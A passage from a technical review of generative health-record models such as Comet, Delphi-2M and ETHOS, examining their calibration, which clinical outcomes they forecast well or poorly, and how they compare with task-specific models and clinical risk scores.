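- Separate corrections can contradict each other. If one formula lowers a patient's 30-day risk of readmission from 12% to 10% and another lowers the 90-day risk from 15% to 9%, the patient appears less likely to return within three months than within one.
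- It cannot handle an estimate of zero directly, because the logarithm of zero odds is not a finite number. The analyst has to replace zero with a small positive risk, and for rare outcomes that choice affects many patients.
- It goes out of date when patients, treatments or coding habits change.

### Calibration within subgroups

A model can be well calibrated overall and wrong for every subgroup. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk, and 100 of them have the outcome. The overall rate matches the prediction even if 800 patients have a real risk of 7.5% (60 cases) and 200 have a real risk of 20% (40 cases). Recalibrating on all 1,000 patients together would change nothing. The hospital would need a separate correction for each group, or a model that uses the information that distinguishes them.

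Few published studies check calibration within patient groups. Shmatko and colleagues report calibration by sex and age, but for ethnic background and deprivation they test how well Delphi-2M ranks people. They also show that both predicted and recorded disease rates rise with deprivation. Waxler and colleagues report AUROC by demographic group for five tasks and leave calibration within subgroups to future work. The main calibration curves for the Tokyo simulator combine all inpatients, from newborns to people over 65. Li and colleagues corrected their model by outcome and horizon, not by patient group.

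A hospital can run the check on its own records, but errors are harder to detect in small groups. In a group with 20 cases, chance alone typically moves the observed-to-expected ratio by about 22%, so the hospital could easily fail to notice that a model understates that group's risk by a fifth.

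## Which outcomes are forecast well and which poorly

In published tests, generative models of health records rank people almost perfectly by their risk of dying soon (AUROC 0.97), but only slightly better than chance by their risk of acute pancreatitis (0.59). Nearly all of these tests measure how well the models rank people, so the predicted probabilities may need correcting even where the AUROC is high.

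Part of this range comes from the choice of test patients. A model that ranks 85-year-olds above 25-year-olds will do well on most diseases without using anything else in the record. Shmatko and colleagues remove this advantage by comparing each person who develops a disease with people of the same sex in the same five-year age band, whereas Waxler and colleagues compare adults of widely different ages. Comet's 0.92 for new dementia in people aged 60 or over is therefore not directly comparable with Delphi-2M's average of 0.76 across diseases.

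### New diagnoses and repeated ones

A diagnosis that a patient already has is far easier to forecast than a new one. Kraljevic and colleagues measured the difference in 2024 with Foresight. At each point in a real timeline, the model listed the most probable next disorders, and the researchers counted the top candidate as correct if it appeared in the record within 30 days:

| Test data | Correct when the next disorder was new | Correct when it was a repeat |
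|---|---|---|
| London general hospital | 30% | 80% |
| London mental health trust | 34% | 78% |
| Boston critical care units | 46% | 79% |

Prediction would be harder in real use, because the researchers removed repeats from the candidates whenever the real next disorder was new, and removed new disorders whenever it was a repeat. With ten candidates instead of one, the model's list for the London general hospital included a correct new disorder 68% of the time and a correct repeat almost every time.

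*Risk Horizons* (2026) reports an even wider gap on more recent Boston data, where its method found 64.6% of repeated diagnoses but only 8.4% of new ones.

A test that mixes new and repeated events can make a model look much better at forecasting than it is. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) proposes the on-time ratio, which is the share of a model's correct predictions of a condition that come no later than the first record of that condition. If a model correctly predicts diabetes at 100 visits, and at 95 of them the patient already had the diabetes code, the ratio is 5%. Penalizing the paper's model for repeating earlier events improved its predictions of new disease but tended to lower its PR-AUC over all events.

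### Death

Death in hospital is among the best-forecast outcomes. In 2024, Renc and colleagues tested ETHOS on 43,309 hospital admissions, 2.0% of which ended in death. Its predictions at admission had an AUROC of 0.921. For death in intensive care, its predictions on arrival in the unit had an AUROC of 0.927 across 7,483 admissions with a death rate of 7.0%.

These scores are higher partly because hospitals admit both people with minor problems and people close to death. Ranking patients is harder when all of them are seriously ill. Among 3,324 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 10.8% died and the AUROC was 0.889.

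Delphi-2M's AUROC for death is higher still, at 0.97 in both sexes, even though the measure compares only people of similar age. But the calculation uses each person's last prediction before death, which often follows a grave diagnosis. In one example from Shmatko and colleagues, a new diagnosis of pancreatic cancer raised a person's predicted death rate almost ten thousandfold. The score reflects how well the model recognizes people who are already dying, and it would be a mistake to expect the same accuracy for deaths ten years away.

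### Return to hospital and length of stay

Readmission is harder to forecast than death, although the horizon is short and the event is common. Comet's AUROC for readmission within 30 days was 0.770 over 10,000 discharges, 10.7% of which led to readmission. ETHOS scored 0.749 for readmission to hospital and 0.807 for readmission to intensive care. For 174 patients with bleeding in the brain, ETHOS's AUROC for readmission to intensive care was 0.667, but the 95% interval ran from 0.402 to 0.839, so the model may have done no better than guessing.

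Renc and colleagues point out that their data do not include readmissions to other hospitals, so a correct prediction of readmission counts as a false alarm if the patient is readmitted elsewhere.

For length of stay, Comet takes the median of 20 simulated stays. Over 10,000 admissions that lasted 5.65 days on average, its typical error was 2.85 days, but this average hides a large difference between short and long stays:

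| Actual length of stay | Share of admissions | Average stay | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 78% | 3.2 days | 1.2 days |
| 7 to 14 days | 15% | 9.5 days | 4.4 days |
| Over 14 days | 7% | 25 days | 17 days |

The last two rows follow from the totals that Waxler and colleagues give for all stays and for stays under 7 and 14 days. The model's errors are largest for stays of more than two weeks. These stays use about 31% of all bed days, so a hospital planning its beds most needs accurate forecasts for them. For short stays, the model's error of 1.2 days is only slightly smaller than that of a simple guess. Someone who knew that a stay would last a week or less, and always guessed the average, would be wrong by about 1.3 to 1.4 days.

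### Worsening of a known chronic disease

Comet ranks patients with a chronic disease fairly well by their risk of a flare-up. Among test patients with heart failure, 19.0% had a sudden worsening within two years that took them to a hospital or urgent care, and Comet predicted these episodes with an AUROC of 0.827. For flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), the AUROC was 0.847. Waxler and colleagues included patients who had already had such episodes, which is appropriate because a doctor treating heart failure wants to know about the next episode whether or not it is the first.

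Their tests of diabetes complications are harder to interpret. They made predictions for people with type 2 diabetes at the time of a drug order and counted the outcome codes that followed. Predictions of nerve damage had an AUROC of 0.914 over one year, but 33.7% of the patients received the code in that year, far too many for all of them to be new cases. The researchers describe excluding patients with an earlier diagnosis from their tests of first onset, but they don't describe doing so here. Most of these codes are therefore probably repeats, and the score partly measures how well the model predicts that a known diagnosis will be recorded again.

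Kidney disease gives a better idea of how well the model forecasts change, because the outcome is a move to a worse stage. In the same diabetes tests, the one-year AUROC was 0.762 for progression from stage 2 to stage 3 and 0.796 for progression from stage 3 to stage 4 or beyond. (Everyone in each of these tests starts at the same stage, which also makes ranking harder.)

### First onset of common diseases

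For new disease, Waxler and colleagues excluded anyone who already had a diagnosis code for the condition. This table compares first onset with flare-ups, both within two years, for the largest Comet model:

| Outcome | Prevalence | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New heart failure | 1.3% | 0.891 | 0.184 |
| Worsening of known heart failure | 19.0% | 0.827 | 0.511 |
| New COPD | 1.1% | 0.839 | 0.114 |
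| Flare-up of known COPD | 12.9% | 0.847 | 0.479 |
| New asthma | 0.8% | 0.782 | 0.065 |
| Flare-up of known asthma | 3.9% | 0.832 | 0.300 |
| New alcohol use disorder | 0.3% | 0.801 | 0.072 |
| Withdrawal in known alcohol use disorder | 10.5% | 0.857 | 0.490 |
| New dementia, age 60 or over | 0.6% | 0.921 | 0.152 |

Predictions of new heart failure have a higher AUROC than predictions of worsening in known heart failure, but a much lower PR-AUC. The AUROC is high because the test includes many young, healthy adults, whom the model easily ranks below older people with heart disease. Few patients develop heart failure, so the PR-AUC is low. Among 10,000 adults, 130 develop it. If the model's scores follow bell curves with an AUROC of 0.891, a clinic would have to flag about 470 people to catch half of those cases, and about 400 of the people flagged would not develop heart failure.

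Delphi-2M covers many more diseases. Its average AUROC was 0.76 across the diagnoses with enough cases to test (906 in men and 957 in women), and 97% of the diagnoses scored above 0.5. The average fell to 0.70 when the model received no information from the ten years before the diagnosis. In another test, Shmatko and colleagues cut off every record on the same date and counted new diagnoses in the second year after that date, which gave an average of 0.69.

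All of these scores measure the daily rates that Delphi-2M computes directly, not its simulated futures, for which the evidence on individual patients is much weaker.

The average also hides large differences between diseases. For asthma and arthrosis (wear of the joints), the model predicts similar rates for people of the same age and sex, so its predictions add little to the average for their group. Predicted rates vary much more for septicaemia, a severe infection of the blood.

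This spread limits the AUROC even for a model that knows every patient's true risk. Suppose half of a group has a 5% risk and the other half a 15% risk. A random case then comes from the high-risk half 75% of the time, and a random non-case 47% of the time. With ties counted as half, the best possible AUROC is

0.5 + (0.75 − 0.47)/2 = 0.64

If the two risks are 1% and 19%, the average risk is still 10%, but the best possible AUROC rises to 0.75. A low AUROC for asthma therefore can't show on its own whether the model misses something important or people of the same age and sex differ little in risk.

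Some common conditions also lack a clear starting point. Redekop, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot medical event prediction using a generative pretrained transformer*, trained a model on a Los Angeles health system's records up to the end of 2021 and tested it on later records. They cut off each patient's history three or six months before the code for the target disease and generated one future, always choosing the most probable token. They counted the disease as predicted if its code was among the *N* most probable tokens at any step.

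With *N* = 20 and a three-month gap, the model caught 53.6% of heart failure cases and wrongly flagged 10.3% of patients without it. For depression, it caught 84.1% but also flagged 68.5% of patients without the diagnosis, which makes the prediction almost useless. The researchers suggest that some of the people it flagged had undiagnosed depression. (They print exactly the same two percentages for chronic kidney disease, so one pair is probably a misprint.)

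The heart failure result may include repeat diagnoses, because earlier heart failure codes were among those the model weighted most heavily when it predicted heart failure.

Redekop and colleagues also tested 14 broad categories of disease, which were no easier to predict usefully. For tumours of all kinds, raising *N* from 1 to 20 increased the share of cases caught from 4.4% to 79.1%, but it also increased false alarms from 1.7% to 56.8%. A broad category contains so many codes that at least one is likely to appear among 20 candidates at some step.

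### First onset of rare diseases

Some models cannot forecast rare diseases because their developers removed the codes for them. Kraljevic and colleagues dropped every concept that occurred fewer than 100 times, partly to protect patients' privacy, and Redekop and colleagues dropped codes that appeared in less than 0.1% of their database. Delphi-2M has tokens for rarer diagnoses, but its average AUROC excludes those with too few cases to test.

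Results vary widely where the codes remain. With a three-month gap and *N* = 1, Redekop and colleagues' model never predicted pancreatic cancer, so it missed every case. This is partly because a future made of the most probable tokens will almost never contain a disease with a 2% chance, even if 2% is a hundred times the average risk. Sampling many futures at random avoids this problem, but rare diseases then require a very large number of samples.

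The same model did better for liver cancer. With *N* = 20, it caught 46.5% of cases and wrongly flagged 1.9% of other patients. Liver cancer often develops after years of hepatitis or cirrhosis, which leave many entries in the record. But if the model were used for screening, most of its flags would still be false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 patients were about to receive the diagnosis, it would find about 46 of them and flag about 1,900 others. For lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, the model caught 32.1% of cases and wrongly flagged 6.0% of other patients.

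### Telling similar diseases apart

A doctor who already suspects a liver disease needs to know which one it is. Waxler and colleagues tested whether Comet could make such distinctions among nine diseases of the liver, bile ducts and pancreas, and among nine rheumatic diseases. For patients who later received one of these diagnoses, they chose up to nine visits from the year before it. At each visit, Comet simulated 40 futures to estimate the patient's risk of each disease in the group over the next 18 months. It made the last prediction at the start of the visit when the diagnosis was first recorded, before any of that visit's tests.

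A disease counted as flagged if it appeared in at least 4 of a patient's 40 simulated futures, an estimated risk of at least 10%. A patient whose probability under the model is 5% still has about a 14% chance of being flagged by chance. For most of the 18 diseases, Comet flagged more than a quarter of the patients for the correct diagnosis weeks ahead, and more than half by the last prediction. These early flags may partly reflect a work-up that doctors had already begun.

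Comet predicted slow-developing liver and pancreatic diseases best. At the last prediction, the AUROC was 0.873 for alcoholic liver disease, 0.833 for chronic viral hepatitis, 0.821 for liver cancer and 0.818 for pancreatic cancer. In all nine patient groups, Comet flagged the correct diagnosis more often than any other.

Rheumatic diseases were harder to tell apart, with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.79. Comet flagged most of these patients for osteoarthritis. In the eight groups of patients with other rheumatic diseases, the correct diagnosis was the second most often flagged in five, the third in two and the fourth in one. Osteoarthritis at the top of the list adds little for a patient with painful joints, but the diseases ranked below it could still help a doctor decide what to test for.

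Every patient in these tests later received one of the diagnoses, so the results don't show how often Comet would flag patients who never develop any of these conditions. Such patients are most of the patients in an ordinary clinic.

### Sudden acute events

Acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas, was the clearest failure in the same tests. Comet ranked patients hardly better than chance until the day of the diagnosis, and even at the start of that visit the AUROC was 0.594. An attack can begin within hours, often when a gallstone blocks a duct, and the record from the months before may contain nothing specific.

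Heart attacks are also sudden, yet Comet's AUROC for a first heart attack within two years (prevalence 1.0%) was 0.801. The artery disease behind most heart attacks builds up over decades, and its risk factors, such as high blood pressure and diabetes, are coded in health records. The model can therefore identify people at high risk without predicting when the attack will happen. A patient with a 5% risk over two years has an average daily risk of about 0.007%.

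Sorting forecasts by probability can also rank urgent events below more probable but less urgent ones. Kraljevic and colleagues give the example of an older patient with crushing chest pain for whom a model forecasts cataracts. Cataracts are common at that age, so the forecast may well be correct, but it is irrelevant in an emergency.

Intensive care is different, because staff and machines record warning signs minute by minute. Lyu and colleagues used TWICE to make predictions 24 hours after patients arrived in intensive care, mostly about the following day. Its AUROC averaged 0.836 across 19 outcomes and 8,995 stays. The outcomes include low blood pressure, low oxygen, kidney injury and the start of mechanical ventilation, but also less serious events, such as an order for a scan. The predicted risk rose as an event approached. The average excludes patients who left intensive care within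 the first day.

### Laboratory values

Comet is much better at predicting which tests staff will order than at predicting an individual patient's results. Given the type of visit, the department and any recorded complaint, it had a PR-AUC of 0.899 for the tests ordered during a hospital stay. Many of these tests are routine, and a baseline that listed the patient's past tests had a PR-AUC of 0.595.

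The test results themselves are much less certain. For patients with diabetes, Comet's typical error for HbA1c about three months later was 1.21 percentage points. If the predicted value were 8%, an error of that size would mean a true value of 6.8% or 9.2%, which call for different treatment. The AUROC for an HbA1c below 7% was 0.761, with a prevalence of 40.1%. For patients with high cholesterol, the typical error in total cholesterol was 43 mg/dL, about a fifth of 200 mg/dL, the common upper limit of the desirable range.

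ETHOS did better at predicting SOFA, a summary score of organ function that runs from 0 to 24. When a patient arrived in intensive care, it predicted the first day's score with a typical error of 1.5 points.

### Why some outcomes are easier

How well an outcome can be forecast depends mostly on how much of its cause is already in the record. At discharge, ETHOS predicted the correct billing group, out of 771, for 84.8% of 28,932 hospital stays, but this is hardly a forecast because the group largely follows from what happened during the stay. The causes of alcoholic liver disease and of death after a cancer diagnosis also appear in the record beforehand. Readmission often depends on things that structured records rarely include, such as whether the patient has help at home, which would explain why it isn't easy to forecast even over 30 days.

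HbA1c is forecast poorly even though it changes slowly and the record usually contains earlier results. Waxler and colleagues made their predictions at the time of a drug order, when the value is likely to change, and Comet's timelines contain neither the dose nor whether the patient takes the drug. The wide value ranges add further error.

How often an event is coded also matters, because a model needs examples to learn from. But asthma is common and still hard to forecast. Many examples let a model learn the average rate accurately, but they don't make up for causes missing from a patient's record, such as a family history of allergy. Psoriatic arthritis is much rarer than osteoarthritis, but it had the highest AUROC of the nine rheumatic diseases, 0.791 compared with 0.696 for osteoarthritis. It usually develops in people who already have the skin disease psoriasis. The diagnosis codes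 for both conditions start with L40, so the record Comet is given often already contains the first three characters of the code it has to predict.

Accuracy generally falls the further ahead a model forecasts. Delphi-2M's average AUC dropped from 0.76 to 0.70 when it forecast ten years ahead. When Redekop and colleagues ended patients' histories six months before the heart failure diagnosis code instead of three, the share of cases caught fell from 53.6% to 48.0%, and false alarms rose from 10.3% to 13.0%.

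Comet's results appear to show the opposite, with a higher AUROC at three years than at one year for 11 of the 14 outcomes that Waxler and colleagues tested at both horizons. For heart attack in people with high blood pressure, it rose from 0.828 to 0.853. This is because the three-year horizon includes the first year and requires less precise timing. If the model predicts a heart attack and it happens in month 14, the prediction counts as wrong at one year but right at three. The heart attack tests also used different groups of patients, 20,301 people at one year and 11,139 at three, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

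The last factor is chance, which no model can remove, but it doesn't always make sudden events hard to forecast. Sickle cell crisis, a sudden attack of severe pain, had the highest AUROC of Comet's five flare-up tests, at 0.913. Sickle cell disease is inherited and lifelong. Some patients have crises far more often than others, and their earlier crises are in their records. Among the test patients, 33.9% had another crisis within two years. Chance may decide the week of the next crisis, but differences between patients matter more over two years. By contrast, many patients with acute pancreatitis have had no earlier attack from which a model could learn their risk.

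The table gives examples for each kind of outcome. "By design" means that the researchers' selection of patients set the share with the outcome.

| Outcome | Model | Horizon | Prevalence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | ETHOS | Rest of the stay | 2.0% | AUROC 0.921 |
| Death in intensive care | ETHOS | Rest of the intensive care stay | 7.0% | AUROC 0.927 |
| Readmission | Comet | 30 days | 10.7% | AUROC 0.770 |
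| Length of hospital stay | Comet | Whole stay | Does not apply | Average error 2.85 days |
| Worsening of known heart failure | Comet | 2 years | 19.0% | AUROC 0.827 |
| Kidney disease in diabetes, stage 3 to 4 or beyond | Comet | 1 year | 10.7% | AUROC 0.796 |
| New heart failure | Comet | 2 years | 1.3% | AUROC 0.891 |
| New asthma | Comet | 2 years | 0.8% | AUROC 0.782 |
| First diagnosis, average over diseases | Delphi-2M (computed rates) | Next entry; ten years ahead | Varies | AUROC 0.76; 0.70 |
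| Lupus | Los Angeles model | 3 months | By design | 32.1% caught, 6.0% false alarms |
| Pancreatic cancer, top candidate only | Los Angeles model | 3 months | By design | None caught |
| First heart attack | Comet | 2 years | 1.0% | AUROC 0.801 |
| Acute pancreatitis, among nine similar diseases | Comet | 18 months | By design | AUROC 0.594 |
| Events in intensive care, average of 19 | TWICE | Mostly 24 hours | Varies | AUROC 0.836 |
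| HbA1c below 7% | Comet | 2 to 4 months | 40.1% | AUROC 0.761 |
| HbA1c value | Comet | About 3 months | Does not apply | Average error 1.21 points |

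## Comparison with models built for a single task

In published direct comparisons, generative record models rank patients about as well as task-specific models, and sometimes better. The result depends heavily on which outcome is being predicted and how strong a task-specific model the researchers chose.

### What makes a comparison fair

A difference in score reflects the models only if the rest of the test is equal. Six conditions matter most:

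- Both models predict for the same patients, and the same rule decides who had the outcome. An AUROC copied from another paper usually breaks this condition.
- Both receive the same record up to the same prediction time. A rival that predicts readmission from the day of admission lacks everything that happened during the stay.
- The researchers tune the rival as carefully as their own model. For decision trees, this includes supplying useful summaries of the record, such as the latest result of each test.
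- The rival has enough labelled examples. Labels usually come from codes already in the record, so a large database can supply millions, while a small clinic may have a few hundred.
- The simulator runs enough futures, and nearly all of them reach the horizon. Otherwise the test partly measures sampling error.
- At least one rival is simple, such as a clinical score or the patient's last test result. If neither complex model beats it, a hospital needs neither.

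None of the studies below meets all six.

### Simulation against trained rivals

Waxler and colleagues trained three kinds of single-task model to compare with Comet: linear or logistic regression, XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees), and transformers trained from scratch. They used up to 5 million labelled histories per task, drawn from Comet's training patients. For each task, they report only the best single-task model.

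Twelve of Comet's 78 tasks, on the contents of a single visit, had no trained rival. The table counts the results of the largest Comet model on the other 66, using AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes and average error for numbers:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Comet better | Tied | Rival better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in type 2 diabetes | 14 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Outcomes in high blood pressure | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
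| Outcomes in hyperlipidaemia (high blood fats) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Flare-ups of a known chronic disease | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| First onset of a disease | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Telling similar diseases apart | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of visits in the next year | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Readmission and length of stay | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 66 | 42 | 2 | 22 |

Comet's lead comes almost entirely from the 18 tasks on similar diseases. Without them, Comet leads 24 to 22, with two ties, and several of those results depend on differences of 0.003.

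The comparison between Comet and the single-task models on the 18 tasks was also uneven. The tasks required telling apart patients with nine related diseases, but the single-task models had been trained on a much wider pool of patients with all kinds of diagnoses. Waxler and colleagues chose that pool because it resembles the patients a system would be used on in practice. The single-task models' AUROCs ranged from 0.438 to 0.609, so most did little better than guessing, and some did worse. A single-task model trained only on patients with liver, bile-duct and pancreas diseases might have done far better.

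Comet's advantage is more convincing for readmission within 30 days, where its largest model had an AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best competing model. With about 1,070 readmissions in the test, an AUROC of this size typically varies by about 0.009 by chance, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. But the advantage depended on scale. The smallest Comet model scored 0.706, below the best competing model, and the middle one scored 0.723.

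Comet also ranked patients better on four of the five flare-up tasks, by 0.027 to 0.039. On the fifth, asthma, the comparison model scored 0.003 higher.

For patients with hyperlipidaemia, Comet scored 0.007 to 0.046 lower than the single-task models on every diagnosis. Waxler and colleagues have no explanation for this. Sampling error cannot fully explain it, because some of these outcomes were common. Heart failure within three years, for example, affected 39.4% of the patients, and Comet scored 0.920 for it, compared with 0.945 for the single-task model.

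How Comet compared with models trained for a single task depended on the outcome being predicted as well as the group of patients. Across all the tests, it was compared with such a model 15 times on heart attack, stroke or the wider category of disease caused by narrowed arteries, and it did better once, tied once and did worse 13 times. It did best on the worsening of kidney disease, with seven wins and a tie in eight tests.

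The comparison also depends on the horizon. Waxler and colleagues tested 14 outcomes at both one year and three years, and for 13 of them Comet did worse relative to the task-specific model at three years than at one. For nerve damage in diabetes, its lead shrank from 0.029 to 0.005. One would expect this if errors compound during simulation and some long simulated futures never finish, because a task-specific model makes only one prediction, whatever the horizon.

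#### How strong the rivals were

The regression and XGBoost models received only the number of times each token appeared in a patient's record. These counts discard the order of events, so a heart attack last week looks the same as one ten years ago. They also separate tests from their results, because Comet uses the same ten value tokens for every test. If a record contains one HbA1c test, one creatinine test, one Q9 token and one Q3 token, the counts do not show which test had the high result.

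This probably helped Comet most on kidney disease, where the trend in creatinine results matters. An analyst building a readmission model for use in practice would include the latest value of each test and the number of recent admissions, and that model could well outperform the ones Comet was compared with in this study.

The single-task transformers received the tokens in order, but Waxler and colleagues tested them on only some tasks and trained each on 1.28 million examples, about a quarter of the maximum available. Even so, a transformer was the most accurate single-task model for length of stay, with an average error of 3.34 days, compared with 3.57 for XGBoost. Comet's average error was 2.85 days. The researchers did not determine how much a single-task transformer would improve with more computing power.

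The measure may have favoured Comet here. Average error is lowest when a model predicts the median stay, as Comet does. The linear regression was trained to minimise squared error, which is lowest when a model predicts the mean, and a few very long stays raise the mean.

#### ARES against XGBoost

Renc and colleagues' later ETHOS system, the Adaptive Risk Estimation System (ARES), updates a patient's risks as new entries arrive. It was compared with an XGBoost model that had better-prepared inputs. The program MEDS-Tab summarized each record as counts, sums, minimums and maximums over several periods, so XGBoost received both values and some information about timing.

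Both models predicted at hospital admission, with the same division of Boston patients into training and test groups. ARES had the higher AUROC for all four outcomes:

| Outcome | Prevalence |
|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 1.85% |
| Admission to intensive care | 15.44% |
| A stay longer than 90% of all stays | 9.01% |
| Any of the three | 20.39% |

The last row shows a practical advantage of simulation. The three separate prevalences add up to 26.3%, but only 20.39% of patients have at least one of the outcomes, because some have more than one. Adding the risks from three task-specific models would count those patients more than once. With simulated futures, the user can count the futures that contain at least one of the events.

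ARES also scored highest in every group when patients were divided by sex and race. Renc and colleagues acknowledge that they compared it only with classical models and that more sophisticated ones could score higher. But the dropout fault that Solo and colleagues found in the original code may have lowered ARES's scores.

### Losing on AUROC but winning on PR-AUC

For the first onset of a disease, the two measures of ranking point in opposite directions. All six diseases affected fewer than 1.5% of patients within two years:

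| New disease | AUROC, best rival | AUROC, Comet | PR-AUC, best rival | PR-AUC, Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPD | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.084 | 0.114 |
| Heart failure | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.125 | 0.184 |
| Dementia | 0.933 | 0.921 | 0.106 | 0.152 |
| Asthma | 0.795 | 0.782 | 0.058 | 0.065 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.822 | 0.801 | 0.027 | 0.072 |
| Heart attack | 0.852 | 0.801 | 0.063 | 0.092 |

Comet does better in one comparison by AUROC and in six by PR-AUC. The counts can differ because AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of patients, wherever they fall in the risk ranking, while PR-AUC for a rare disease depends mostly on the patients ranked highest.

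Take an exaggerated example with 1,000 patients, 10 of whom develop a disease. A simulator gives eight patients a high risk, and four of them develop the disease. It gives the other 992 an estimate of zero. A task-specific model gives 200 patients the same raised risk, and all 10 cases are among them. With ties counted as half, the scores are:

| Model | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.70 | 0.21 |
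| Task-specific model | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The simulator is the better choice for a clinic with eight free appointments, because the eight patients it ranks highest would include four of the 10 future cases. Eight patients picked at random from the 200 selected by the task-specific model would include fewer than one on average. The task-specific model is the better choice for a screening programme that can test 200 people, because it would find all 10 cases. The simulator would find about five, since its ranking is no better than chance after the first eight patients.

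Comet's estimates resemble those of the simulator in this example. With 60 futures per patient, many people at low but unequal risk receive an estimate of exactly zero, so the model cannot rank them against one another. Patients at high risk have the event in several futures, so they still rank at the top. Waxler and colleagues suggest that generating more futures per patient might raise the AUROC.

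The PR-AUC results are less certain than Comet's six wins out of six suggest. The researchers enriched the test sets with cases and then reweighted them, so one person without a heart attack counts about as much as ten people with one. A few patients without the condition who are ranked as high risk can therefore change the PR-AUC considerably. For asthma, the middle-sized Comet model scored 0.083, well above the largest model's 0.065. Still, if the models were equally good and the six tests independent, Comet would have only a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six.

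### Clinical scores and single measurements

Waxler and colleagues did not compare Comet with any score that doctors already use. That omission matters most for heart attack and stroke, where such scores are common and Comet did worst.

Shmatko and colleagues compared Delphi-2M with QRISK3, SCORE2, PREVENT and the Framingham score, which predict heart and artery disease using fixed formulas that combine facts such as age, smoking and blood pressure. Delphi-2M ranked people by risk about as well as these scores, and about as well as a dementia score developed for UK Biobank. It predicted death better than the Charlson and Elixhauser indices, which rate a patient's existing diseases.

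The heart scores had the advantage of using blood pressure and cholesterol, which Delphi-2M does not receive. But they probably relied on measurements taken when participants joined UK Biobank between 2006 and 2010, more than a decade before the diagnoses being predicted, while Delphi-2M had diagnoses up to 2020. The researchers also had to estimate missing values for the scores, and a score designed for ten-year risk may do less well over a year or two.

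The researchers also compared Delphi-2M with MILTON, a machine learning system that predicts a similar range of diseases from 67 biomarkers, such as blood test results. Delphi-2M generally had the higher AUROC across 410 diagnoses. This evidence is weaker, because they took MILTON's scores from its publication instead of running both systems on the same people. Delphi-2M could also use diagnoses recorded shortly before the one it had to predict, whereas MILTON depended on the biomarker measurements in UK Biobank.

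Like its other scores, these results test Delphi-2M's computed rates, not its simulated futures.

A single HbA1c test predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M, both for the next event and at horizons of up to 24 months. Doctors also use HbA1c to diagnose diabetes, so a raised result may mean that the patient already has the disease but it is unrecorded. A history of earlier diagnoses can't easily match a measurement so close to the outcome. The test is therefore a better way than the model for a doctor to assess a patient's risk of diabetes.

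Comet does receive laboratory results, but task-specific models still predicted future values more accurately. These are the average errors about three months ahead:

| Test | Best task-specific model | Comet |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c (percentage points) | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| Total cholesterol (mg/dL) | 31.4 | 43.0 |
| LDL cholesterol (mg/dL) | 26.6 | 31.5 |
| HDL cholesterol (mg/dL) | 10.1 | 11.6 |

Comet predicts one of ten value ranges and then draws a number at random from within it, which adds error that a regression avoids. Neither model was compared with the simplest baseline, which repeats the patient's last result. Jing and colleagues used that baseline for laboratory values because earlier work had found it better than both structured record models and GPT-4o.

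In emergency care, Renc and colleagues compared ETHOS with early warning scores such as NEWS and MEWS, which give points for abnormal vital signs. The two tasks were to predict, when a nurse first assesses a patient, whether the patient will be admitted to hospital and whether they will die or be transferred to intensive care within 12 hours. ETHOS ranked patients by risk more accurately than the scores on both tasks. It also did better than logistic regression, random forests, gradient boosting and several neural networks, and it performed best on a third task, predicting return to the emergency department within 72 hours of discharge.

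NEWS uses a few measurements that a nurse can add up at the bedside, while ETHOS uses the patient's whole coded history. The comparison with NEWS therefore shows that the history is useful, but it can't show that simulation is the best way to use it.

### Answering the question without simulating

*EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes a question and a patient's history and returns a probability in a single run.

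A question consists of a code and a time window. For the invented heart failure patient, the code is a hospital admission and the window runs from discharge to 30 days later. A window can also end at an event, so the user can ask about "death before discharge". The user can add conditions, such as the patient surviving the stay, or ask about a family of codes at once.

The model is a small transformer with about 22 million parameters. It reads the history, any conditions and the window, and produces a list of numbers *h*. Each code *c* in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, *E*[*c*], and a constant, *β*[*c*]. The probability that the code occurs in the window is

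p = σ(*h* · *E*[*c*] + *β*[*c*]), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If the total in the brackets is −2 for a hospital admission, the patient's risk is 12%.

To train EveryQuery, a computer picks a random patient, a random moment and five random windows, then checks which codes occurred in each window in the real record. It does this 5 million times. The loss treats every code as a separate yes-or-no question, so each window supplies thousands of training answers. One training run took 135 minutes on a single graphics processor. The researchers did not choose the training questions to match the test questions, so EveryQuery is zero-shot in the same sense as Comet, although it was trained on questions of this form.

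#### Results against one simulator

Chandak and colleagues compared EveryQuery with MEDS-EIC-AR, an open-source generative record model with 102 million parameters. They trained both models separately on three sets of records:

| Data | Patients | Questions | Average AUROC of EveryQuery | Average gain over the simulator (95% interval) | Questions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston hospital | 240,000 | 38 | 0.849 | 0.143 (0.117 to 0.170) | 100% |
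| Large academic medical centre | 1.9 million | 100 | 0.836 | 0.127 (0.105 to 0.148) | 94% |
| Northwestern intensive care | 24,000 | 27 | 0.866 | 0.016 (−0.004 to 0.038) | 67% |

The first two gains, which the paper reports as 14.3% and 12.7%, are in percentage points of AUROC. On the Northwestern data, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also drew questions at random to check that they had not picked favourable ones, and EveryQuery did better on at least 95% of these random questions on each dataset.

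At the academic medical centre, EveryQuery's lead over the simulator was largest for rare outcomes. Among patients with diabetes, 0.6% received a code for low blood sugar within a year. EveryQuery's AUROC for this outcome was 0.926, and the simulator's was 0.547.

#### How much the weak baseline explains

The simulator ran only 20 futures per patient. At a risk of 0.6%, there is an 89% chance that none of the 20 contains the event, so most patients tie at an estimated risk of zero. Running hundreds of futures would have narrowed the gap. SCOPE would probably have narrowed it too, and it can be used here because this simulator merges each test and its value into a single token. The researchers mention such methods but did not test them.

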